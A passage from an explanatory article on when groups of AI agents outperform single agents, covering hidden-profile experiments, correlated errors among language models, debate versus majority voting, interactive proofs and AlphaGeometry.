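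| 3 | | | flight booking, hotel booking |
| 4 | | | itinerary |

The first agent gets stuck because it cannot work out a price without the profile. The second cannot even start.

A map of one-to-one dependencies cannot show an ability that only the pair has. On such a map, an arrow from x to y means that x alone is enough for y, so anything the pair can reach lies at the end of a chain of arrows that starts from a single item. Whichever agent holds that item could follow the chain alone. For example, if the map has an arrow from the flight options to the best price, the first agent seems able to book the trip unaided. If no arrows lead to the best price, even the pair seems unable to book it.

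Logicians call such rules Horn clauses. Spera builds on a 1976 result by van Emden and Kowalski, which implies that this step-by-step procedure finds everything that follows from the rules. Spera, who works for the software company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method, calls the paper's three-item counterexample "intentionally minimal". It is meant to warn that two harmless agents may reach a dangerous goal together.

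Joint requirements seem to be common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools, but this does not show how often different agents would hold the separate pieces.

### Hidden profiles

The closure treats an item as available to the group as soon as any member has it. In a real group, that member must also offer it, and the others must believe and use it. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks in which the facts every member knows favour the wrong option.

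Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example with seven equally convincing facts for option A and four for option B:

| | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| Member X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Member Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Member Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Whole group | 7 | 4 |

Each member sees a case for B, by four facts to three, although the group as a whole has a strong case for A.

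Discussion may not correct this, because a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. Suppose that each of the three members has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know. A shared fact then has a 66% chance of coming up, while a fact known to only one member has a 30% chance. On average, members mention about 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A. Stasser and Titus expected a second bias to make this worse, since people tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer.

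They tested these ideas on students, who met in groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read all the information, groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time. In one version with hidden information, each member saw only two of the best candidate's good points but all four of a rival's. Groups with hidden information tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion. What members remembered afterwards suggested that the discussion had reinforced their one-sided impressions of the candidates.

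### Telling is not enough

In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that all three members knew, but the quality of their decisions was affected only by how much they discussed facts that just one member knew.

People can also choose wrongly after hearing all the facts. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, gave people partial information that led them to favour one of three applicants for a professorship. In the first of two experiments, the participants then read a record of an imaginary discussion that included every fact. The researchers estimate, from a comparison with real groups, that almost half of all groups would fail even if their members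 shared all their information and coordinated perfectly. People tend to think less of facts that contradict their first choice. They may do so without being stubborn, because they check surprising facts more closely and so find more weaknesses in them.

Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, accordingly argue that groups need to improve both how they discuss information and how they process it. (By "synergy" they mean a better decision than any member could have made alone.)

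Two recent experiments tried to help groups of people by adding a language model as a facilitator, which only guided the discussion and did not know the facts. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), groups of five chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator brought up about three more of the 30 facts than unaided groups did. But only 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of unaided groups, a difference that could easily be chance. If the assisted groups had counted the points they mentioned for and against each city, 63% would have chosen correctly. So at least 40% of these groups had mentioned enough evidence to identify the best city but chose another.

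Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had much better results in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. Their groups of three chose the best of three job candidates 32.6% of the time without help and 56.5% with a GPT-5 facilitator. Their facilitator decided when to step in and could argue against an emerging consensus, while Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator posted every 90 seconds and mainly collected and tallied facts.

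The tasks also differed, in that every member's facts favoured the same wrong city in the city task, whereas each member's facts pointed to a different candidate in the hiring task. Members in the hiring task therefore seem to have started out disagreeing, which Stasser and Titus expected to make hidden profiles easier to solve. Córdova and colleagues also told people how to identify the best candidate, and counted a group as correct only if all three members chose that candidate. Assisted groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may come from better agreement. Accuracy rose as much when the facilitator wrote to each member privately as when it wrote to the whole group, although members who were messaged privately revealed hardly more private facts about the best candidate than members of unaided groups did (1.9 on average, against 1.7).

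### Groups of language models

In hidden-profile tests that Anthropic reported in August 2026, groups of four agents chose between two options in areas such as hiring, investment and buying property, over 400 episodes per model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, the best-performing model, were right about 85% of the time. The other models' groups were right only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, so the shared facts must have misled most of them. Anthropic reports each model's results separately, so the agents in a group apparently differed only in the facts they held.

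These results do not show whether agents failed to share the decisive fact or failed to believe it. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tried to separate these two failures in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, using HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks.

In one task, four agents choose a place of refuge. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has well-supplied hotels, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has a private clue:

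- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two clues imply that the bridge will flood, and the last two imply that the truck is stuck on the tunnel route. It takes all four clues to show that North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice. This is a conjunctive ability with two levels of rules.

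Li and colleagues compared people with GPT-4.1 on this task and two others:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at using a complete set of facts but worse at assembling one through discussion. Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, while single agents given all the facts averaged 80.7%.

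The researchers then changed the discussion in several ways, using 18 of the tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals everything in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The ordinary scores in the table are oddly low compared with the 55.0% that Gemini 2.5 Flash groups scored on the full set of tasks, so the table may exaggerate the gains. But the last row is close to a perfect score whatever the starting point. The models' main difficulty was sharing the facts, and they used them well once they were shared. People seem to have more trouble than the models with using shared facts, although the comparison is not exact because the models revealed everything before a consensus could form.

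Instructing the agents helped less than changing the procedure. On the three tasks used to compare agents with people, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised their score from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

Larger groups gained less from discussion. It raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, though only five tasks used groups of seven. Conjunctive tasks, in which every agent's clue is necessary, should get harder as groups grow. If each agent has an independent 80% chance of offering its clue, a group of three will share all its clues 51% of the time and a group of seven 21% of the time.

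### One agent with all the facts

In experiments by Anthropic and by Li and colleagues, a group could know more than any of its members, but it generally did not infer more than one agent with all the information could.

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent exception. After each message, a controller chooses who speaks next and what to ask for, such as a new fact or a challenge to the leading answer. The controller never answers the question itself. On HiddenBench, averaged over 12 models, groups that took turns were right 26% of the time, agents with all the facts 70%, and groups under the best controller 83%.

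The informed agents, however, answered without any discussion, while the groups could write many messages before voting. An informed agent allowed to write as much as a group and check its own reasoning might well catch up. On a second set of tasks, about planning group travel, even groups that simply took turns beat the informed agents, by 50% to 37%, which suggests that one quick answer from all the facts is a weak baseline. The controller also may not explain all of the rise from 26% to 83%, because Babu and colleagues' prompts told agents which facts only they could see, and Li and colleagues' prompts did not.

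### Do different models pool facts better?

In most of these experiments, the agents in a group were copies of one model. Li and colleagues tested groups they call heterogeneous, but only by telling some agents to dissent, which is a small difference. One dissenter raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Babu and colleagues tested groups of different models. One group combined Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Phi-4 and Mistral-24B, and the researchers rotated the models so that each received each set of facts in turn. They also ran groups of four copies of each model. Averaging over the four rotations and over the four groups of copies gives a fairly direct comparison:

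| Type of controller | Different models | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Small trained network | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Language model | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Language model that can end the discussion | 88.4% | 90.5% |

There were 58 tasks, so one task is worth 1.7 points and most of these differences are tiny. Mixing the models neither helped nor hurt much, though scores this high leave little room for improvement. Every mixed group also had a controller, so the results do not show how different models would pool facts on their own.

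Babu and colleagues conclude that it matters which model receives which facts, because accuracy under the fixed rules ranged from 87.9% to 96.6% across the rotations. But the rotation that did best under the fixed rules did worst with the language model that could end the discussion, at 82.8%. Much of the variation may therefore be chance.

Weak members were a clearer problem. A group of four small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, scored only 58.6% with the controller that could end the discussion. In such a group, the other members cannot simply outvote or ignore a weak one, because it may have a fact they need.

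Teams of different models may also coordinate less well. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), which did not use hidden profiles, all six mixed teams coordinated worse than teams of copies of the same models, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The researchers suggest that different models may have to reconcile their ways of communicating and planning. Most of the mixed teams did better on the parts of the task that needed no coordination, and five of the six had nearly the same total score as the teams of copies.

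Hidden profiles spread facts among agents, but groups can also combine skills, which agents cannot pass on in a message as they can facts. When a neighbour in the AI Village describes a screen to DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek learns what is on that screen but will still need the neighbour to describe the next one.

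## Combining agents that make different mistakes

Agents that all have the same facts can still complement one another if they go wrong on different questions. The classic result here is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose that a group votes between two answers, that each voter is right more than half the time, and that the voters' errors are independent. The majority then approaches certainty of being right as the group grows. The independence condition matters as much as the voters' accuracy:

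| Voters | Each right 70% of the time, independent | Each right 70%, always agreeing | Each right 40%, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 70% | 24.7% |

The gains in the first column come from aggregation alone and need no exchange, so they do not count as an emergent ability.

### How often models share mistakes

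Real voters fall between independence and complete agreement. Suppose one question in five contains a trap that fools everybody, and on the other questions each voter is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each voter is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote of five is right only 78.7% of the time, and adding more voters can't raise that above 80%.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) derives a similar limit from a statistical model of shared errors. Using 174,384 votes by 28 language models, Li and Hai fitted the statistical model to half the questions and predicted how committees would do on the other half. Its predictions accounted for about 97% of the variation in the committees' losses, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independent errors.

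In the largest survey of shared mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined questions that pairs of models both got wrong on two public multiple-choice leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random errors would have matched a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this agreement, since good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

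A simple formula turns such correlations into a number of independent votes. If N voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth roughly

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so voters with a correlation of 0.5 can never be worth more than two. (The formula is exact for the variance of an average and only a guide for majority votes.) The measured values are low. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* puts a panel of nine AI judges at about 2.2 independent votes: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. For rough numerical estimates by small models, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds that 30 answers from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

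Giving copies of one model different instructions does not seem to solve the problem of shared errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested this approach in competition mathematics. Some copies were told to start with small cases and others to work backwards, in the hope that they would make different errors, but the method did not work.

Shared mistakes can make a large committee less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

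### When mixing helps without any exchange

Mixing models can still improve a forecast if the members are both accurate and different. For forecasts that are averaged instead of put to a vote, there is an exact identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread of the members around their average

Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Each forecast lies 0.15 from the mean of 0.75, so the spread is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the averaged forecast has a squared error of 0.085 − 0.0225 = 0.0625. This is lower than the forecasters' average error, as it always is when they disagree, but much higher than the better forecaster's error of 0.01.

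In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best mix of models to supply five forecasts per question on 113 questions about world events. The best mix had two forecasts from a specially trained version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was third in accuracy but the hardest to replace. Leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1.

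The result supports mixing these frontier models, though less strongly than it may appear. The researchers chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it. They also allowed at most three forecasts per model, so no single model could have filled all five places.

Less correlation between agents does not guarantee a more accurate vote. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined a small Llama model with a small Qwen model, the correlation between agents' correctness fell by 0.175, but the vote's accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

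### Do diverse groups beat able ones?

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page made the bolder claim that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones. In their model, every possible solution has a value, and exactly one is best. A solver starts from some solution and improves it by its own method until the solver gets stuck. In a group, each solver takes over where another stopped, until nobody can improve the result.

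The theorem assumes that all solvers agree on which of two solutions is better, and that no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point. It also assumes that for every solution short of the best, some solver in the population can improve on it, and that one type of solver has the best average result. If these assumptions hold and the pool of candidates is large enough, there is some group size at which a random group does better than the same number of top scorers.

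A small example shows why. There are four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4:

| Starting from | Strong solver reaches | Weak solver reaches | Relay reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.75 | 4 |

A team of two strong solvers still averages 3.5, because both get stuck at 3. If the strong and weak solvers work separately and keep the better result, they average 3.75. Only the relay always reaches 4. Neither solver alone can reach 4 from solution 1, however long it has, so the relay's ability to do so is emergent in the sense used here.

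The proof works in the same way. In a very large pool, the top scorers are all copies of the best solver, so they get stuck in the same places, while a random group is likely to include a solver who can improve on those answers. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. The economist Daniel Kuehn defended Hong and Page against her in 2017, but *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that the copies and the random selection have nothing to do with either diversity or ability. It also proves a rival theorem, "Ability trumps diversity", from assumptions meant to make the comparison fairer.

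The critics are right that the theorem does not show that diverse groups are better in general. It does identify conditions under which they would be, but language models may not meet two of them. If models share most of their blind spots, there will be flawed answers that none of them can improve. And models that disagree about a question usually have no agreed score for comparing their answers.

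### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

Du and colleagues introduced debate between language models in 2023. They reported that copies of one model debating each other did better than a single copy on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the debate and how much came from having several answers.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that the exchange by itself adds nothing on average. The paper models an agent's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers. The agent picks an answer at random in proportion to the weights, then adds 1 to the weight of each answer it sees in the next round.

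Suppose every agent starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. An agent that sees five answers, including its own, adds 1 to the matching weight for each. It can expect three right answers and two wrong ones, which would bring its weights to 9 and 6, still 60%. If all five answers are right, its belief in the right answer rises to 11/15, or 73%, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 6/15, or 40%. These changes cancel out on average. The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears from, but Choi and colleagues extend the result to mixed groups by tracking a measure of the whole group's belief instead.

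The crucial assumption is that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one, because agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. Real debate can do better if wrong agents correct themselves more readily than right agents give way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that if a wrong agent becomes right with probability a in each round, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b, average accuracy moves towards a/(a + b). The same debate can therefore help weak agents and harm strong ones. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, accuracy moves towards 75%, so after one round agents that start at 60% improve to 66%, while agents that start at 90% fall to 84%.

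Debate can make the final vote less accurate by making the agents agree, even when their average accuracy stays the same. If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. If debate brings them all to the same answer and each is still right 70% of the time, the vote is also right only 70% of the time. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, five copies of a small Llama model all gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that copies of small models conformed strongly even when each read only two others' answers.

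Choi and colleagues' experiments mostly fit their theory. On seven tests, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% by voting and at most 73.8% in any form of debate. With copies of a small Llama model, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. The vote used only the agents' first answers, so it took less computation than the debates. When the researchers used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, the accuracy of five-round debates rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. Debates therefore produce many right answers that the agents later discard. Each team used a single model, and even in a further test of "heterogeneous" teams, the agents differed only in their personas.

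### Three kinds of diversity tested

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether real diversity among agents can make debate work. The researchers used 23 openly available models from 11 families, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, in more than 5,500 runs. They varied the agents' personas, temperature (the randomness of their word choice) and underlying models. Most teams had three agents that answered in three rounds, so the researchers compared them with a majority vote over nine independent answers.

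For teams of copies, averaged over all 23 models, the results were:

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine | Debate with diverse personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |

Debate improved on a single answer in most tasks but never clearly beat the vote. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents read one another's answers. Debate therefore had an advantage in the comparison.

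Giving the models personas made them perform worse. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether diversity was the cause by building 11 teams for each model, ranging from three nearly identical personas to three very different ones. The nearly identical personas lowered scores the most, by 7.3 points on common-sense questions. Greater diversity recovered some of the loss on academic questions. Playing any role seems to distract a small model, but team members with different roles are at least not all distracted in the same way. Varying the temperature made no measurable difference.

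Mixing the models is the most fundamental of the three differences. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 88.4%, and a vote over nine answers from the same models in the same proportions scored 89.4%. Debate won in only 83 of 320 comparisons, and its deficit was almost the same on a second set of problems. Teams of five agents built from four models did about as well in debate as in a vote. In one arrangement, which included the weakest model twice, debate beat the vote by 2.8 points on academic questions. That was the only significant win among many comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

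The exchange did help these teams. In a smaller test, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of their initial wrong majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. This may be because one stronger member often has the right answer when most of a mixed team is wrong, while a question that most copies of a model get wrong is probably hard for all of them. Across the debates, helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones by almost two to one, which counts against the assumption that right and wrong answers persuade equally well. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange, but collecting more independent answers and counting them helped at least as much as the debates did.

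Some weak and middling teams also beat their best member by 10 points or more, in 19 combinations of team and task. In those cases, voting gained an average of 16.4 points over the best member and debate gained only 13.5, so the improvement does not look like an emergent ability. Part of both gains may come simply from having nine answers, since the best member answered only once.

A technical fault skewed one comparison in the other direction, making debate look 1.8 points worse than voting. Debate transcripts grow with every round, and five of the models ran out of room to reply, so they returned blank answers that counted as wrong. The difference disappeared once the researchers gave the models more room.

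### Other mixed teams and their baselines

Studies published in 2026 compare mixed teams with different baselines, so their results seem to conflict. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) compared debating teams of different models with teams of copies of a single model, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most mixed teams scored between the worst and the best teams of copies. Using only the best model would usually give better results than mixing, but someone who doesn't know which model is best can avoid the worst result by mixing.

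Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, found a much larger benefit. Three copies of Llama-3.1-70B averaged 42% accuracy after debating hard mathematics problems. When gpt-oss-120b replaced one copy, the average rose to 71%. The share of changed answers that ended up wrong fell from 89% to 35%.

The two Llama agents evidently gained a lot from the exchange. The 71% seems to include gpt-oss-120b's own answers, which would raise the average even if the Llama agents learned nothing. But even if gpt-oss-120b was right every time, the Llama agents must have averaged at least 56% to bring the group to 71%. The experiment does not compare the group with gpt-oss-120b working alone. If that model would have scored 71% or more, the Llama agents were only catching up with a stronger model, and the group had no ability that its best member lacked.

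The teams of stronger models that Pappu and colleagues studied show the same pattern. Without a hint about who the expert was, they never beat their best model, but their discussions beat a plain majority vote on all five benchmarks. The gain was 2 to 7 points on four benchmarks and 14 points on Humanity's Last Exam, where the vote scored 14% and the discussion 28%. The researchers deliberately combined models of unequal ability, and an equal vote lets weak members outvote a strong one. Discussion gave the strong member a chance to persuade the others. In separate ranking tasks, teams did better when members deferred to the expert and worse when they looked for a compromise.

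By contrast, Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams did slightly better by voting. However, the discussions in Pappu and colleagues' study ran for four rounds, so they used more resources than the vote. The discussions' advantage could come from the extra thinking, the exchange between agents, or both.

Training can make models better at debating. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trained small models to debate, and a team of two different Qwen models then gained 5.0 points on average from debating. However, the team with the highest final score, 56.9%, consisted of two differently trained versions of the same base model.

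Different models can also teach one another. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025), four small models from different developers solved problems, and a solution was added to a shared memory only if all the other models accepted it. The models then trained on the accepted solutions. Their average scores were 8.8 to 18.9 points higher than before this training, and 2.9 to 6.5 points higher than with the best method in which a model learned without peers. A mixed group improved faster than groups of similar models. The exchange mattered, but afterwards each model could use its new ability without the group.

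### Tasks with nothing to count

Most of these tests have short answers that a program can count. When agents write stories or propose ideas, there is no majority answer, and reading one another's drafts may be more useful. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model debate creative tasks, and an AI judge scored the results. With Qwen3-8B, debate scored 74.0 for scientific ideas, while choosing the best of five first drafts scored 67.2. The budgets were unequal, but a single agent revising its own draft reached only 69.7. Repeated runs of the debate produced less varied ideas.

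Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite with biographies. Judges found support for 55.6% of the checkable claims in debated biographies and 64.6% of those in nine pooled independent ones. Perhaps exchange helps agents develop ideas but also spread false facts. Both comparisons used teams of copies of the same model, so they do not show whether different models would help one another more.

### What small models leave open

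Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because frontier models already do so well on standard tests that debate can barely improve their scores. Using small models makes the effects of debate easier to detect, but the results may not predict what frontier models would do.

The leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied suggest that better models share more of their mistakes, so they have less to correct in one another. But better models may also be better at recognising a sound argument, which would make right answers more persuasive than wrong ones and give debate the advantage it lacks in Choi and colleagues' theory. Personas did less harm as models became more capable. On Llama-4-Scout, the largest model in the pool, diverse personas beat the vote by 4 points on academic questions and 2 on common sense, though Ferreira and colleagues rightly call this an anecdote.

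Pappu and colleagues' teams included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and much weaker models, so the experiments tested whether a team can follow its expert more than whether equals can correct one another. A clearer test of correction between equals would give three similarly strong frontier models problems that each often fails. It would compare their debate with a vote among the same models and with the strongest model working alone, using the same number of tokens for all three methods.

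## One agent proposes and another checks

Agents in a debate judge one another's answers by the reasons given, and a wrong answer can come with persuasive reasons. A group is much better off if one member can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, even if that member could not have found the right answers itself.

Checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. A computer might need longer than a lifetime to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given 600-digit number, but it can check a proposed pair in an instant by multiplying them. Claude took about an hour to find its rule for Knuth's odd grids, and a short program can confirm that the rule works on any particular grid by following the arrows.

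How reliable the checker has to be depends on how often the proposer is right. Suppose that a checker accepts every right answer but also lets through some of the wrong ones. The table gives the share of accepted answers that are right:

| Proposer is right | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | 1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| half the time | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 time in 20 | 34% | 84% | 99.8% |
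| 1 time in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 91% |

Even a careless checker is useful on easy problems. But when only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a checker that accepts just 1% of wrong answers still accepts about ten of them for every right one.

### Interactive proofs

Since 1985, computer scientists have studied what a weak checker can learn from a powerful partner it has no reason to trust. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with an ordinary computer that a statement is true. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true statement, and no prover, whatever strategy it uses, may have more than a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one.

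The standard example concerns two graphs, A and B, with the same number of points. They are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by supplying the relabelling, which the verifier checks line by line. Showing that they are not isomorphic is harder, because the verifier would have to rule out every possible relabelling, and 30 points allow more than 10³² of them. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way round this in the 1980s:

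1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. The verifier compares this with the coin, and rejects the claim if the prover was wrong.

Suppose that A is a hexagon and B is two separate triangles. Each has six points with two lines at every point, but shuffling the labels cannot join two triangles into a hexagon, so the prover can always tell which graph was shuffled. If A and B were both hexagons, a shuffled copy of A would look exactly like a shuffled copy of B, and the prover could only guess, with a half chance of being right. A prover that falsely claims the graphs are different therefore passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. With large, tangled graphs, the verifier may not know how the prover tells them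 apart, but the calculation is the same.

The verifier's questions have to be unpredictable. If the prover knew the coin tosses in advance, it could answer every question correctly even when the graphs were the same. More generally, if the verifier used no randomness, the prover could work out the whole conversation beforehand and submit it as a written proof, so the interaction would add nothing.

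A verifier who can only read a written proof can check answers to problems in the class NP, those whose answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that if an efficient verifier can also ask random questions, one prover can convince it of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. One problem in PSPACE is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A written proof of the answer might have to cover every reply the opponent could make.

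Shamir built on a method for checking very long sums. For example, adding up g(x, y) = xy + x + 1 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1 gives 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7. The verifier asks the prover for the sum over y, leaving x as a variable. The correct answer is 3x + 2, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 7. A prover who falsely claims a total of 8 must send a different formula, such as 4x + 2, whose values add up to 8. The verifier then picks a random whole number x from 0 to 100 and tests the formula there. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the verifier misses the false claim with a probability of at most 1/101.

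With 100 variables the sum would have 2¹⁰⁰ terms, far too many to add up. The verifier needs only 100 rounds, fixing one variable at random in each, and then calculates g once at the end. (The random values must come from a larger range, to keep the total chance of error small.)

László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund showed that two provers who cannot talk to each other extend the verifier's reach again, to the class NEXP. Problems in this class can have solutions too long for the verifier to read. The verifier questions the provers separately and compares their answers, as a detective does with two suspects. If the provers could confer, they would be no more useful than one prover, and the verifier would be limited to PSPACE again. The group's added ability therefore requires the verifier to communicate with both provers while they are kept from communicating with each other.

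### Did the prover already have the ability?

In all these protocols the prover can work out the answer alone, so the pair is no better than the prover at finding it. But the verifier gains a justified belief in the answer, which neither party could have produced alone. The verifier cannot solve the problem, and has no reason to believe a prover who merely announces that two graphs differ. After 20 rounds the verifier has a good reason to believe it, whatever the prover's motives.

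An AI agent called Aletheia solved the main case of an Erdős problem in ordinary mathematical prose. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system for translating mathematics into Lean. The system turned the paper containing Aletheia's result into 8,513 lines of code that Lean accepts, so readers no longer had to rely on the prose being right to trust the theorem.

The sceptic's case is weaker for real proposers, which are not all-powerful. A language model may write one sound proof and nine faulty ones without being able to identify the sound one, so a reliable checker also improves what the pair can deliver. If the checker only sorts finished attempts, the process is close to aggregation with a better rule than voting, but when Lean's error reports guide the next attempt, the improvement depends on exchange between proposer and checker.

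### AlphaGeometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, January 2024) provides the clearest test of such a combination, with its parts scored separately. It presents AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system with two parts. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra until it can deduce nothing more. A small language model then proposes a construction, such as a new point, and the engine tries again with that addition.

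To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for instance, the language model suggests marking the midpoint of the third side. This splits the triangle into two halves with matching sides, and the engine can then finish the proof. The engine's geometric rules are Horn clauses, like those in Spera's travel example, so adding a point lets the engine derive more facts.

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students:

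| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with constructions from human-designed rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The table has no score for AlphaGeometry's own language model working alone. During the search, the model writes only constructions and the engine makes every deduction, so the model could not complete a proof in that role. GPT-4's score of zero shows only that a general model of the time could not write a full proof by itself either.

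The engine alone solved 14 problems, and extra time would not raise that number, because the engine stops within minutes, once its rules yield nothing new. The language model's suggestions therefore account for 11 more problems, which the engine could not have solved with any amount of computing. The version with human-designed rules ran 250 processes for an hour and a half, which is comparable computing power to AlphaGeometry's, so computing power does not explain AlphaGeometry's lead over it.

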